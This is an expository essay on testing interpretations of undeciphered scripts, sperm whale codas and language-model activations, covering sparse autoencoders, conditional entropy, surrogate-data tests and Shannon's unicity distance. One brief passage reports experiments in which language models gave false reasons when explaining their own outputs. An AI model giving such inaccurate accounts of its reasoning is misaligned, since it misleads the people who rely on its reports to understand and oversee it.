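# Testing interpretations of unknown signal systems: undeciphered scripts, whale calls and the internals of neural networks

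## What does it mean to test an interpretation when nobody knows the right answer?

Archaeologists, biologists and AI researchers all study signals that nobody can translate. One proposes that a sign on a clay seal stands for a word, another that a dolphin's whistle works as a name, and a third that a pattern of numbers inside a language model stands for a bridge in San Francisco. Each proposal is an interpretation, a claim that a particular signal or internal state has a particular meaning.

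A translator unsure of a Portuguese idiom can ask a Portuguese speaker, whose reply serves as ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on the translator's own theory. Researchers studying undeciphered scripts, whale calls or the internals of neural networks have no such speaker to ask, so they have to test their interpretations indirectly. How well they can do this depends on what would make an interpretation true and on what they can do to the system.

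### Three kinds of system

An unread script is a set of signs, found on surviving objects, whose last readers died long ago. Examples include the signs of the Indus Valley civilisation and Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island. Decipherment means working out the values of the signs so that people can read the texts, and Robinson argues in *Lost languages* that it comes in degrees. All trained Egyptologists would agree on the meaning of virtually every word of a hieroglyphic inscription. Most scholars think they can read perhaps 85 per cent of Maya inscriptions, though they still disagree about many individual glyphs. No reading of the Indus signs or Rongorongo has satisfied most specialists. The corpus, meaning all the surviving material, grows only when somebody finds more of it.

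Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short patterned series of clicks, and dolphins whistle to one another. Because these calls are still in use, biologists can keep recording them and note who called, who was nearby and what they did next. But nobody can ask a whale whether a proposed translation is right. The animal's reaction is useful evidence of how the call affects it, though far from enough to confirm or reject the translation.

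A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic that its developers train to predict the next piece of text. Investigators can record everything that happens inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of such networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have more access and control than is possible in biology. They also point out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

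### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms the list, each computing a new list from the previous one by multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear step. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. The final activations are converted into probabilities for the next word fragment, but the intermediate ones have no labels.

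Single neurons, the individual numbers inside a network, tend to respond to several different kinds of thing, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, although early researchers hoped each would stand for just one. So researchers now mostly look for features that spread over many neurons. Such a feature is a direction, a fixed set of proportions among the activations.

A toy layer with two neurons might compute the activations 3 and 4 on some word. Suppose there are three candidate features, which are the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The pair (3, 4) equals 3 × A plus 4 × B. It also equals 5 × C, since 5 × 0.6 is 3 and 5 × 0.8 is 4. Both descriptions are exact, but the first uses two features and the second uses one.

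A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find descriptions like these. It converts the activations into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. It learns the dictionary of features during training. Because the training favours descriptions with few active features, the SAE would produce 5 × C in the toy case. The researchers chose this criterion, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

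*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The layer studied computes over 10,000 numbers per word fragment (the exact figure is proprietary). The largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a dictionary of 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature responded especially to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

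For each feature, an SAE supplies only a direction and a strength. A person or another model then looks at the inputs on which the feature is active and writes a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". This label is the interpretation, and it can be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels did not match their behaviour.

The word "feature" makes this easy to miss because it has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find a worse ambiguity. Researchers use the word both for something inside the model and for something in the world,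 such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In the toy example, C is a vehicle, and we can't determine its content from the pair (0.6, 0.8).

### What would make a claimed meaning true

The conventions of the people who wrote a script determine what its signs mean, so any competent scribe could once have given the right answer. A sign means "fish" because writers and readers used it that way, and another sign would have worked just as well. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) compares such conventions to the custom of eating with chopsticks.

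A claim about an animal call concerns both the information the call carries about the caller, its group or its situation, and what receivers do with that information. A call can carry information that receivers don't use. For example, it might vary reliably with the caller's size even though no listener takes any notice.

Claims about activations divide in the same way. Chalmers sorts theories of mental content by whether they appeal to information or to use. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so a neuron that fires at edges represents edges. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects on later processing and behaviour. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. An information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstractions like addition or democracy,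 and a use principle often leaves several answers possible.

The information a state carries is not enough to settle what the state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that some brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and that in poor light a horse sometimes triggers it too. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, with no mistakes. The correlations are the same either way. Landau and Keren propose looking at the parts of the system that use the state, and at what the system is set up to do with it. In a language model, the parts that use the state are the later layers.

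Whether this counts as "meaning" is disputed, because activations may have no community of users. In Chalmers' examples, a plus sign means addition because of how a community uses it, while an edge-detecting neuron represents edges because of its causal connections to them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that even the words a model prints lack meaning, on the grounds that communicative intentions are necessary to settle which conventions govern a given use of a word. That argument is about outputs, but it seems to apply even more strongly to activations, which nobody uses to communicate. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) goes further and treats the question of why a particular neuron gives a particular result as senseless.

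Landau and Keren counter this with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that internal states can acquire content through learning, without any convention, once feedback has given them a stable role in successful behaviour. Shea's view seems to fit the work of interpretability researchers better, since a claim about an activation predicts something about later layers whatever one calls it. But it also makes the claim more modest. "This direction stands for the bridge" becomes a statement about causes and effects in one network, and no authoritative reader has ever known the answer.

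### Gavagai

In 1960, W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known philosophical treatment of interpretation from scratch, a task he called radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains it step by step. In Quine's example, a linguist meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other rabbits and in front of an owl, and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents.

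Even if every answer fits the translation "rabbit", the answers would fit just as well if "gavagai" meant an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief time-slice of one, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit time-slices. A linguist could try to rule out rabbit parts by pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that the linguist must first translate the local expression for "is the same as". If it really means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Gareth Evans and Fodor later tried to strengthen the objection to Quine, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard maintained that some compensating translation, however odd, will always be available.

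Interpretations are underdetermined when several of them fit all the evidence so far. New evidence can resolve much of this underdetermination. Quine considered a language with separate words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". A linguist who only listens hears one remark at a time, and won't learn that the speaker who said "rabbit" would also have agreed to "animal". The linguist can distinguish the three words by asking the speaker which ones apply in different situations.

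More words can also resolve the ambiguity in the toy layer. For a single word, 3 × A plus 4 × B and 5 × C are equally good descriptions. If further words give (6, 8) and (1.5, 2), which are in the same proportion, C looks like the better description. If they give (3, 0) and (0, 4), A and B look better.

No observation of a speaker's behaviour can show whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, and he called this indeterminacy. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its data, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because rival translations remain even after we have settled on a complete theory of the physical world. But he counted only the speaker's observable behaviour among the facts that could settle a translation,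 and that restriction is hard to accept for a system whose internals we can inspect.

Some interpretations remain tied even when we can look inside the system. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which an SAE produces more, finer features or fewer, coarser ones depending on the experimenter's choices, with no principled way to choose between the results. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it helps us predict the network's behavior and intervene on it for a given purpose. Quine similarly thought translators had good pragmatic reasons to choose "rabbit".

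### From Karl to computers

Quine's student Donald Davidson changed the task in 1973 and renamed it radical interpretation. His interpreter builds a theory that states the conditions under which each sentence of the speaker's language is true. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. Building such a theory is difficult because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. If a speaker calls emeralds "blue", her word "blue" may mean green, or she may be wrong about the color of emeralds.

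Davidson started from the principle of charity, the assumption that a speaker is a rational agent whose beliefs are more or less like one's own. A decipherer who expects an ancient tablet to make sense is assuming this about other human beings. There is much less reason to assume it about a whale or a neural network.

Even with charity, errors can cancel out. In one of Davidson's examples, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so "Rome is a city in Italy" still comes out true. Davidson thought this was as harmless as having both Fahrenheit and centigrade as temperature scales. It matters more when testing a single sign or feature, because a wrong value can go unnoticed if the values around it are wrong in a matching way.

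Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more to work with. Imagine knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles that compose him, their history and their causal dependences. From those facts, "solve for the rest": his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. David Lewis was not offering a practical method. He was asking how far the physical facts settle the others, and he proposed six constraints on any solution:

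- Karl should believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given his life history (charity).
- His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his behaviour.
- He should take part in a convention of truthfulness, so that he wants to say "lion" only when a lion is present and believes that his partners want the same.
- The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
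- His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- His beliefs and desires should stay the same whether one states them in his language or in the interpreter's.

Lewis granted that individual words might stay indeterminate, as in Quine's examples, and that imperfect solutions might tie. But he would not accept that two perfect solutions could disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If somebody proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, it would show only that some constraint was still missing. He called this a credo, and he had no proof of it. Still, when two readings tie, it is sound practice to look for a further constraint before declaring that there is no answer. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later conceded that he had posed the problem too individualistically by starting from the facts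 about Karl alone.

Chalmers applies the project to AI and calls it computational interpretation. The given facts are the network's structure, weights (the numbers fixed by training), activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. The unknowns are its goals, models of the world and probabilities. He uses versions of belief and desire minimal enough to apply to a thermostat, so that the project can proceed without first settling whether machines have minds.

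He also thinks a list of active concepts would be far from enough. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He wants a "thought log" that records whole propositions and the system's attitude to each.

Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task. Interpreting a neural network nearly is one, because researchers have almost all the computational facts about it. But Lewis also relied on constraints from common sense about persons, which everybody shares, and we have no comparable common sense about networks. Chalmers expects one principle to carry over, that a system acts in ways it takes to further its goals, though he accepts that much of human psychology may not. He also says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of what gives internal states their content.

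### What an investigator can do

A decipherer has less evidence than Quine's linguist, who could at least ask speakers questions. A whale biologist can watch the whales' behaviour but can't get a yes or no answer from them. An interpretability researcher comes close to knowing as much about a network as Lewis's interpreter knows about Karl, the man he is trying to interpret, whose physical facts are all available to him.

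| | Unread script | Whale and dolphin calls | A language model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read more material | Only if more turns up | Yes, by recording more | Yes, on any input the researcher chooses |
| Ask the users | No, they are dead | No | The model can answer, but not reliably |
| Play signals back | No | Yes | Yes, in effect, by writing chosen activations into a layer |
| Edit the internals | No | No | Yes, down to a single number |
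| Rerun under identical conditions | No | No, animals and circumstances change | Yes, apart from small rounding differences |

When asked, language models readily explain their reasoning in fluent English, but these explanations also need to be interpreted. Chalmers cites experiments in which they often gave false reasons for what the model had said.

The tests in the lower rows matter because they let an investigator create a case on which two readings disagree. Biologists do this by playing calls to animals, and interpretability researchers do it by changing one activation and leaving everything else the same. A decipherer can use only the test in the first row, and has to hope that such a case turns up. That is why Robinson's most useful criterion for a decipherment is that it gives consistent readings of new samples, preferably when someone other than the original decipherer applies it.

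## How do we know that the signals carry meaning at all?

Everyone who proposes a reading of the Indus signs assumes that the signs record a language. If they don't, all of these readings are wrong, and finding more inscriptions won't help. Whale biologists face a similar problem when they ask what a variation in a coda means before anyone has shown that it matters to whales. Researchers in both fields have used statistics to compare the signals with a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the claimed meaning or structure were absent. The result depends heavily on which null model they choose.

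### Are the Indus signs writing?

Archaeologists found the first Indus seal in 1872–73, and for more than a century almost everyone took Indus signs to be writing. Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2004) argued in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* that the signs never recorded speech.

Their simplest argument that the Indus signs are not writing is that the texts are too short. Archaeologists have found between 4,000 and 5,000 inscribed objects. The inscriptions average 4.6 signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Linear Elamite, the script of the Indus people's closest literate neighbours, survives in only 21 or 22 inscriptions, but most of them are longer than the longest Indus text.

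The archaeologist John Marshall suggested in the 1920s that Indus scribes wrote their long texts on bark, palm leaves or cloth, which then rotted. Farmer, Sproat and Witzel replied that every ancient society known to have written at length on perishable materials also left long texts on durable ones, such as pots, walls or stone. Nobody has found Indus inkpots, brushes or styluses that active researchers accept as genuine, either. This argument relies on an absence of evidence, but it's fairly strong because thousands of Indus objects survive. In *$10,000 Prize Announced by Farmer, Sproat, and Witzel* (2004), the three promised to pay for a single inscription of at least 50 signs, distributed as in true scripts of the period, and to declare their model false if one was found.

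Their other main argument is about how often signs occur. Four of the 417 signs in the standard catalogue account for 21 per cent of all occurrences, and 20 signs account for more than half. Scripts that record sounds do have a few very common signs, but Farmer and colleagues found almost the same distribution in Scottish coats of arms as in Egyptian hieroglyphs. Overall frequencies therefore can't distinguish writing from other symbols.

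One test of whether Indus signs stand for sounds is how often they repeat within single inscriptions. Signs for sounds should repeat even in short texts, as the letter "e" does in most English sentences. One 17-sign inscription contains ten of the 18 most common Indus signs, but none of its signs appears twice. Across all the catalogued inscriptions, ten of the 20 most common signs never or almost never repeat within an inscription.

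This is stronger evidence against the signs standing for sounds than against them standing for whole words, since a seal giving a name and a title has little reason to repeat a word. Even if the signs aren't writing, they can still mean something. Farmer and colleagues compare them to Near Eastern emblems that had religious, political and social functions without recording speech.

### Conditional entropy

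In 2009 Rao, Yadav and colleagues made a statistical case for language in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*. They started from the observation that the order of signs in a language is neither rigid nor random. In English, "q" almost always comes before "u", while many different letters can follow "e". Conditional entropy measures how much freedom there is, on average, in the choice of the next sign:

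C = − Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j | i) log P(j | i)

Here P(i) is the proportion of signs that are sign i, and P(j | i) is the probability that sign j comes right after sign i. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The sequence A B A C A B A C A has eight adjacent pairs, of which four start with A, two with B and two with C. That gives P(A) = 1/2 and P(B) = P(C) = 1/4. After A, the next sign is equally likely to be B or C, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After B or C, the next sign is always A, which is 0 bits. The conditional entropy is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.5 bits. The rigid sequence A B C A B C would score 0. If all three signs were equally likely at every step, the score would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

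Rao and colleagues calculated this quantity for 1,548 lines of Indus text, containing about 7,000 signs, and for Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit, English, DNA, bacterial proteins and a computer program. They also created two sets of texts to represent non-linguistic symbols. In one, any sign could follow any other with equal probability, which they thought was roughly true of the Vinča symbols of prehistoric Europe. In the other, each sign had only one possible successor. This was their model of kudurrus, Mesopotamian boundary stones carved with the symbols of gods.

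The Indus score was close to those of the languages, especially Sumerian and Old Tamil, and far from those of both artificial sets. Rao and colleagues concluded that this, together with earlier evidence of syntax, made it more likely that the script represents language. Physics Today attributed a stronger conclusion to them, that the script "has the structure of a language".

### Why a middling score settles so little

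We can't tell from a score of 0.5 bits where a sequence came from. A B A C A B A C A could be a coded message or a record of someone's dinners, with rice (A) every other night and fish (B) and eggs (C) alternating in between.

A sequence can get such a score even without rules about order. Suppose somebody draws signs blindly from a very large bag in which 90 per cent are A, 5 per cent are B and 5 per cent are C. Each draw is independent of the one before, so there is no syntax, yet the conditional entropy is only 0.57 bits because A is so common. A few signs dominate the Indus inscriptions too, and this alone will lower their score below the maximum.

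Richard Sproat, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, repeated the comparison in 2014 with real non-linguistic systems in place of the artificial ones. *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* compared 14 writing systems with seven non-linguistic ones, including totem poles, Pennsylvania barn decorations and the icons in five-day weather forecasts. Kudurrus had the highest conditional entropy of all, although Rao and colleagues had modelled them as having almost none. Chinese had the lowest. Writing and non-writing overlapped thoroughly between these extremes, with the Indus signs in the middle.

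Sproat also generated 3,373 fake Indus texts by drawing signs at random, each about as often as it occurs in the real texts. The fakes scored higher than most of the other systems but close to the scores of some genuine languages.

This comparison has some problems. Sproat couldn't reproduce the 2009 calculation exactly, because the paper left out some details of how it estimated the probabilities of rare pairs. The collections also differ in size, and small ones tend to give higher scores. Sproat checked the size effect on Arabic headlines, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lines, and found it too small to explain the kudurru result. The exact ranking may be unreliable, but a better estimate seems unlikely to separate the two groups.

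Even if Rao and colleagues claimed only to have raised the probability that the signs are writing, their evidence does so only if a middling score is more likely for writing than for the alternatives. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95 per cent of writing systems and 90 per cent of non-linguistic systems have middling scores. A middling score then multiplies the odds in favour of writing by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 51. If the only alternatives were the two artificial extremes, completely random and completely rigid order, the same score would be almost decisive. Nearly all the force of the 2009 argument comes from that choice of alternatives. The score does rule out both extremes, but few people thought the signs fitted either.

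Sproat then looked for better statistics, and the best was the share of repeated signs that immediately follow a copy of themselves. In A A B A C D B, three signs are repeats and one of them immediately follows its copy, so the share is 1/3. It was 0.58 for a set of Indus seals and 0.035 for English. Sproat also trained 100 classifiers on this and other measures, and 98 of them labelled the Indus seals non-linguistic.

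The classifiers were right only about 80 per cent of the time on systems they hadn't seen, and always guessing "writing" would have been right 66 per cent of the time. When Sproat tested them on Sumerian, which certainly was writing, 92 out of 100 got it wrong, apparently because the Sumerian collection consisted of short texts. The two most useful measures both partly track text length. So the statistics partly reflect the fact that Indus texts are very short, which still looks like the best evidence on either side.

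The dispute remains open. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) covers a November claim that nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions had been read, but it still presents the non-linguistic view as possible.

### An alphabet of clicks

In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from a clan of Caribbean sperm whales. Biologists had previously sorted this clan's codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues instead described each coda as a combination of four features, and called the result a "phonetic alphabet":

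- Rhythm is the pattern of gaps between clicks, regardless of speed. Gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds have the same rhythm as gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. There were 18 rhythms.
- Tempo is the total duration of the coda, which clusters around five values.
- Rubato is a smooth lengthening or shortening over successive codas, finer than the differences between tempos.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end of a coda that otherwise matches its neighbours. About 4 per cent of codas had one.

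If rubato can go up, go down or stay level, and an ornament can be present or absent, then 18 rhythms and 5 tempos give 18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540 possible combinations. Whales that used them all equally often could convey about 9 bits per coda, compared with 4.4 bits for 21 coda types. But this is only an upper limit, and a high limit doesn't show that codas carry meaning, since the order of a shuffled pack of cards has a much higher limit and carries no message.

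The case for communication depended mainly on rubato and ornamentation. When codas from two whales overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for non-overlapping codas of the same type. From this, Sharma and colleagues inferred that whales perceive and control rubato. They also found that ornamented codas were more common at the beginnings and ends of a whale's call sequences, and that other whales more often joined in or fell silent after them. They offered no translation, and Shane Gero, a biologist on the team, told IFLScience that they did not know the function or meaning of the new features.

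The comparison of durations has a weakness. Overlapping codas come from the same few seconds of the same encounter, but the codas in the comparison group don't have to. The whales might match durations only because of something else happening at the time.

### Scrambling the whales

Cordivari (2026) registered predictions and pass criteria, then tested these claims on the public data from the original studies. The method relies on surrogate data, which are altered copies of the real recordings. An analyst scrambles the relationship under test, leaves as much else as possible alone, and repeats this many times. If the scrambled copies show the same pattern as the original, the relationship isn't needed to explain the pattern.

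Two whales that are both calling steadily will often call just after one another by accident, so a raw count of "replies" is weak evidence of turn-taking. The count has to be compared with counts from surrogates, which are copies of the data with the timing scrambled. Cordivari compared three ways of scrambling the timing, and first checked each for bias on artificial data in which no whale responded to any other. On such data, a good surrogate should give a z-score (the number of standard deviations between the data and the average surrogate) near zero.

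| Surrogate | How it works | z when no whale responds |
|---|---|---|
| Interval permutation | Shuffle the gaps between each whale's own codas | −0.19 |
| Rotation | Slide a whale's whole record along in time | −4.43 |
| Jitter | Move each coda by up to 2 seconds either way | −2.97 |

Suppose a whale calls at 0, 3, 8 and 10 seconds, with gaps of 3, 5 and 2. Interval permutation might reorder the gaps as 5, 2 and 3, which puts the calls at 0, 5, 7 and 10. This keeps the whale's usual spacing but removes any coordination with its partner. Jitter might instead move the last two calls to 9.5 and 9.8 seconds, which is too close together for real codas. The surrogate whale's calls then often follow one another within the time window, which distorts the comparison.

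Rotation has a milder version of the same problem. It inflated this self-following by 40 per cent, compared with 238 per cent for jitter. DeRuiter and Solow also note, in *A rotation test for behavioural point-process data*, that their approach treats events as having no duration. That is reasonable if the events are short compared with the gaps between them. Codas can last nearly two seconds, and a chorusing whale produces one roughly every four seconds, so the assumption is doubtful here. An analyst who used only rotation or jitter would have found a shortage of turn-taking even among whales that ignored each other.

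Cordivari also checked that interval permutation could detect turn-taking when it was there. Adding simulated whales that responded raised z steadily from −7.04 to +12.75.

Sharma and colleagues had defined turn-taking as a coda that starts within two seconds after another whale's coda ends. In the real data, Cordivari found this in 153 of 1,125 adjacent pairs, or 13.6 per cent, well below the 23.4 per cent expected by chance under interval permutation (z = −6.97). Eleven of the 12 recordings had less turn-taking than their own surrogates. Overlap was unusually common, occurring in 25.4 per cent of adjacent pairs, against about 16 per cent under rotation or jitter. Given how those two surrogates performed on turn-taking, the overlap result is probably less secure.

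"Below chance" means that the whales' calls fell in the two-second window less often than they would have if the whales were calling independently. The whales seem either to call over each other or to wait longer, and both suggest some coordination. The data record when sounds reached the recorder, and Cordivari calculates that a constant one-second delay would erase both effects, so the result holds only if the whales were within roughly 750 metres on average.

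All of this fits badly with the idea that whales exchanging codas take turns, as people do in conversation. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* found that one whale's next coda is predictable from up to ten of its partner's earlier ones. But this doesn't show that the whales take turns, because choir singers are also predictable from one another while singing at the same time.

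### Rubato and ornamentation under the same treatment

Cordivari predicted that neither rubato nor ornamentation would survive two further controls. One was to allow for the mix of rhythms in each sequence. The other was to vary the length of pause that counts as the end of a sequence, in case either pattern depended on how the analyst divided the recording.

Ornamentation failed the registered criterion. Its link with the edges of sequences appeared only when the cut-off was between 10 and 15 seconds, and even then the mix of rhythms explained a third to a half of it. The link may also result partly from how ornaments and sequences were defined, because Sharma and colleagues identified an ornament by comparing a coda with its nearest neighbour within ten seconds.

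The results supported rubato, so Cordivari's prediction was half wrong. Durations changed more smoothly than in the surrogates at every cut-off, with z between 6.4 and 19.4. The effect remained when Cordivari left out any one recording, and also within single rhythms, where every coda has the same number of clicks.

A follow-up then tested whether whales match each other's rubato. Nearby codas from different whales deviated from their usual tempo in similar ways (a correlation of 0.30), but jittered surrogates, with no link between the whales, reproduced the whole correlation. Such a correlation can arise without imitation, just as two joggers who both slow down as the afternoon gets hotter will have correlated speeds even if neither can see the other.

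This doesn't prove that whales disregard rubato. Jitter moves codas by only a couple of seconds, so if whales imitate each other over minutes, the surrogates might preserve the effect and the test could miss it. Cordivari rightly concludes only that rubato is real structure and that its use in communication has not been shown. Sharma and colleagues do not appear to have replied in public.

### Structure, use and meaning

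Claims about these systems are easier to assess if we separate structure, use and meaning. A signal system has structure if it contains patterns that a suitable null model can't reproduce. The structure has a use if something in the system, such as another whale or a later layer of a network, responds to it. Its meaning is what it conveys to whoever or whatever uses it.

In *Rhythm of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) damaged recordings of whale codas in several ways, for instance by swapping in clicks from other codas, and checked whether their findings came out the same on the damaged audio. Five of their ten main statistics passed. They also found that the order of successive codas shows a dependence that rhythm alone can't reproduce. They claim only that the codas have structure, and leave meaning and perception to behavioural research.

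To show that a signal is used, researchers have to find that differences in it affect the receiver, which is why they play calls back to whales. Even that wouldn't settle the question of meaning. A reviewer of *Evidence of social learning across symbolic cultural barriers in sperm whales* objected to calling codas symbolic, because they signal which group a whale belongs to. Human accents similarly have structure and help listeners guess where a speaker comes from, but they don't assert anything.

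In a language model, the features that a sparse autoencoder finds are structure, and later layers may or may not use them.

Signals can carry meaning without having language-like structure. An alarm call can consist of a single sound, with no sequence to analyse. Scholars know which god each symbol on a kudurru stood for, but they could not have learned this from the entropy of the carvings.

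## How much material is needed before only one reading fits?

If a script records a language but only a few signs survive, many different sets of sound values will turn them into sensible words. As more text turns up, more of those sets produce nonsense until only one is left. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon showed how to estimate how much text this takes for a cipher, an amount he called the unicity distance.

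### Counting false solutions

Claude Shannon's simplest example was a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so a codebreaker has only 26 keys to try. His hidden message was CREAS, from the middle of "increases". After three letters, four readings still had a fair probability. After four letters, two remained, CREA and PERN (as in "supernatural"). Based on English letter statistics, PERN had a 63 per cent chance of being correct, but the fifth letter ruled it out.

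A substitution cipher is harder because its key is a table that can replace each letter with any other, in any order. There are 26! possible tables, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so the entropy of the key, which is the amount of information the codebreaker has to find, is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits.

The codebreaker can find it out because English is predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. In real English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, since so much of it follows from the letters before. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language. Dividing one by the other gives the unicity distance, as Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, calculates:

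88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6 letters

A wrong substitution table turns a message of N letters into a more or less random string, which has a probability of about 2^(−3.2N) of reading as English. There are 2^88.4 tables, so the expected number of false solutions is 2^(88.4 − 3.2N). At 20 letters, that is about 22 million tables, though many of them give the same text because they differ only in letters that don't occur. The expected number falls below one at 28 letters, because 88.4 divided by 3.2 is about 27.6. At 40 letters, it is about one in 800 billion.

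Shannon reached almost the same answer by a different route. He put the redundancy at only about 2.3 bits, which would give 38 letters. But short messages don't use the whole alphabet, so the codebreaker needs only part of the table, and allowing for this lowered his figure to about 27. The agreement is partly luck, but Shannon also reported that in practice the true figure lies between 20 and 30. The formula is less accurate for very short messages. Pommerening notes that it gives 1.5 letters for the shift cipher, while Shannon's example took five.

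He concluded that a solution is trustworthy if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and "highly suspicious" if the text is about as long or shorter. One of his examples was the secret messages that enthusiasts had found in Shakespeare's plays.

### What flexible readings do

Shannon's codebreaker has to use one table throughout. Decipherers of ancient scripts often allow themselves more freedom, such as reading a sign as "ba" in one place and "pa" in another, or treating it as decoration when it doesn't fit. If they can read every occurrence of a sign in k ways, each occurrence adds log₂ k bits of freedom. This cancels part of the redundancy, so the unicity distance rises to 88.4 / (3.2 − log₂ k).

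| Readings allowed per sign (k) | Freedom added per sign | Redundancy left per sign | Signs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 3.2 bits | 28 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2.2 bits | 40 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.2 bits | 74 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.2 bits | 442 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | None | No amount is enough |

At k = 10, a longer text increases the expected number of false solutions, by a factor of nearly 5,000 for every hundred extra signs. The table's figures also favor the decipherer, because they don't account for the bigger key needed to list several values for each sign instead of one.

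Real scripts have signs with several values, so allowing a sign more than one value is not a mistake in itself. The letter "c" has two main sounds in English, but the next letter usually determines which one applies. Flexibility becomes a problem when the decipherer can choose between values at will.

Supplying missing vowels is one such choice. Shannon pointed out that deleting the vowels from a message before enciphering it cuts the redundancy to a third or a quarter, which would raise the number of letters needed from 28 to between 83 and 110.

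### When nobody knows the language

Shannon also assumed that the codebreaker knows the language, the type of cipher and how likely each message is. He thought an unknown type of cipher was a fairly minor problem, because the choice between types can be counted as part of the key. A choice between known languages can be counted the same way. People speak about 7,000 languages today, so picking one of them adds log₂ 7,000, or 12.8 bits, to the key. At 3.2 bits per letter, the codebreaker needs only four more letters.

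The problem is much harder if the language is not on the list. Without a dictionary or any letter statistics, nobody can say which decipherments are probable, and the 3.2 bits shrink to the redundancy that all languages share. Shannon imagined intercepting a message between Martian invaders, and thought that any probabilities assigned in advance would be nearly meaningless.

Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete from about 1800 to 1450 BC, is closer to the Martian case than it looks. It shares some 60 syllable signs with Linear B, which Michael Ventris showed in 1952 to record Greek. Scholars can therefore pronounce most of a Linear A text if the signs kept their sound values, but they can't understand it. Braović, Krstinić and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean*, class it as a known writing system with an unknown language.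 In Shannon's terms, the decipherer has most of the key but lacks the redundancy needed to check the rest.

About 1,400 Linear A inscriptions survive, according to Proto Thema. The news site Stuff puts the total at about 7,500 characters, or roughly five per inscription. If the language were known, this would seem to be enough. Even if every value in a 90-sign syllabary were unknown, the key would have log₂(90!), or about 459 bits, so with just one bit of redundancy per sign, 459 signs would be enough to determine it. But many Linear A tablets are inventories, and lists of goods and quantities contain little evidence of grammar.

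Elizabeth Barber worked out in her 1974 book *Archaeological Decipherment* how much text each type of script needs before a decipherment can be proved. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that Linear A has barely enough text if its language is related to a known one, and still too little if it isn't.

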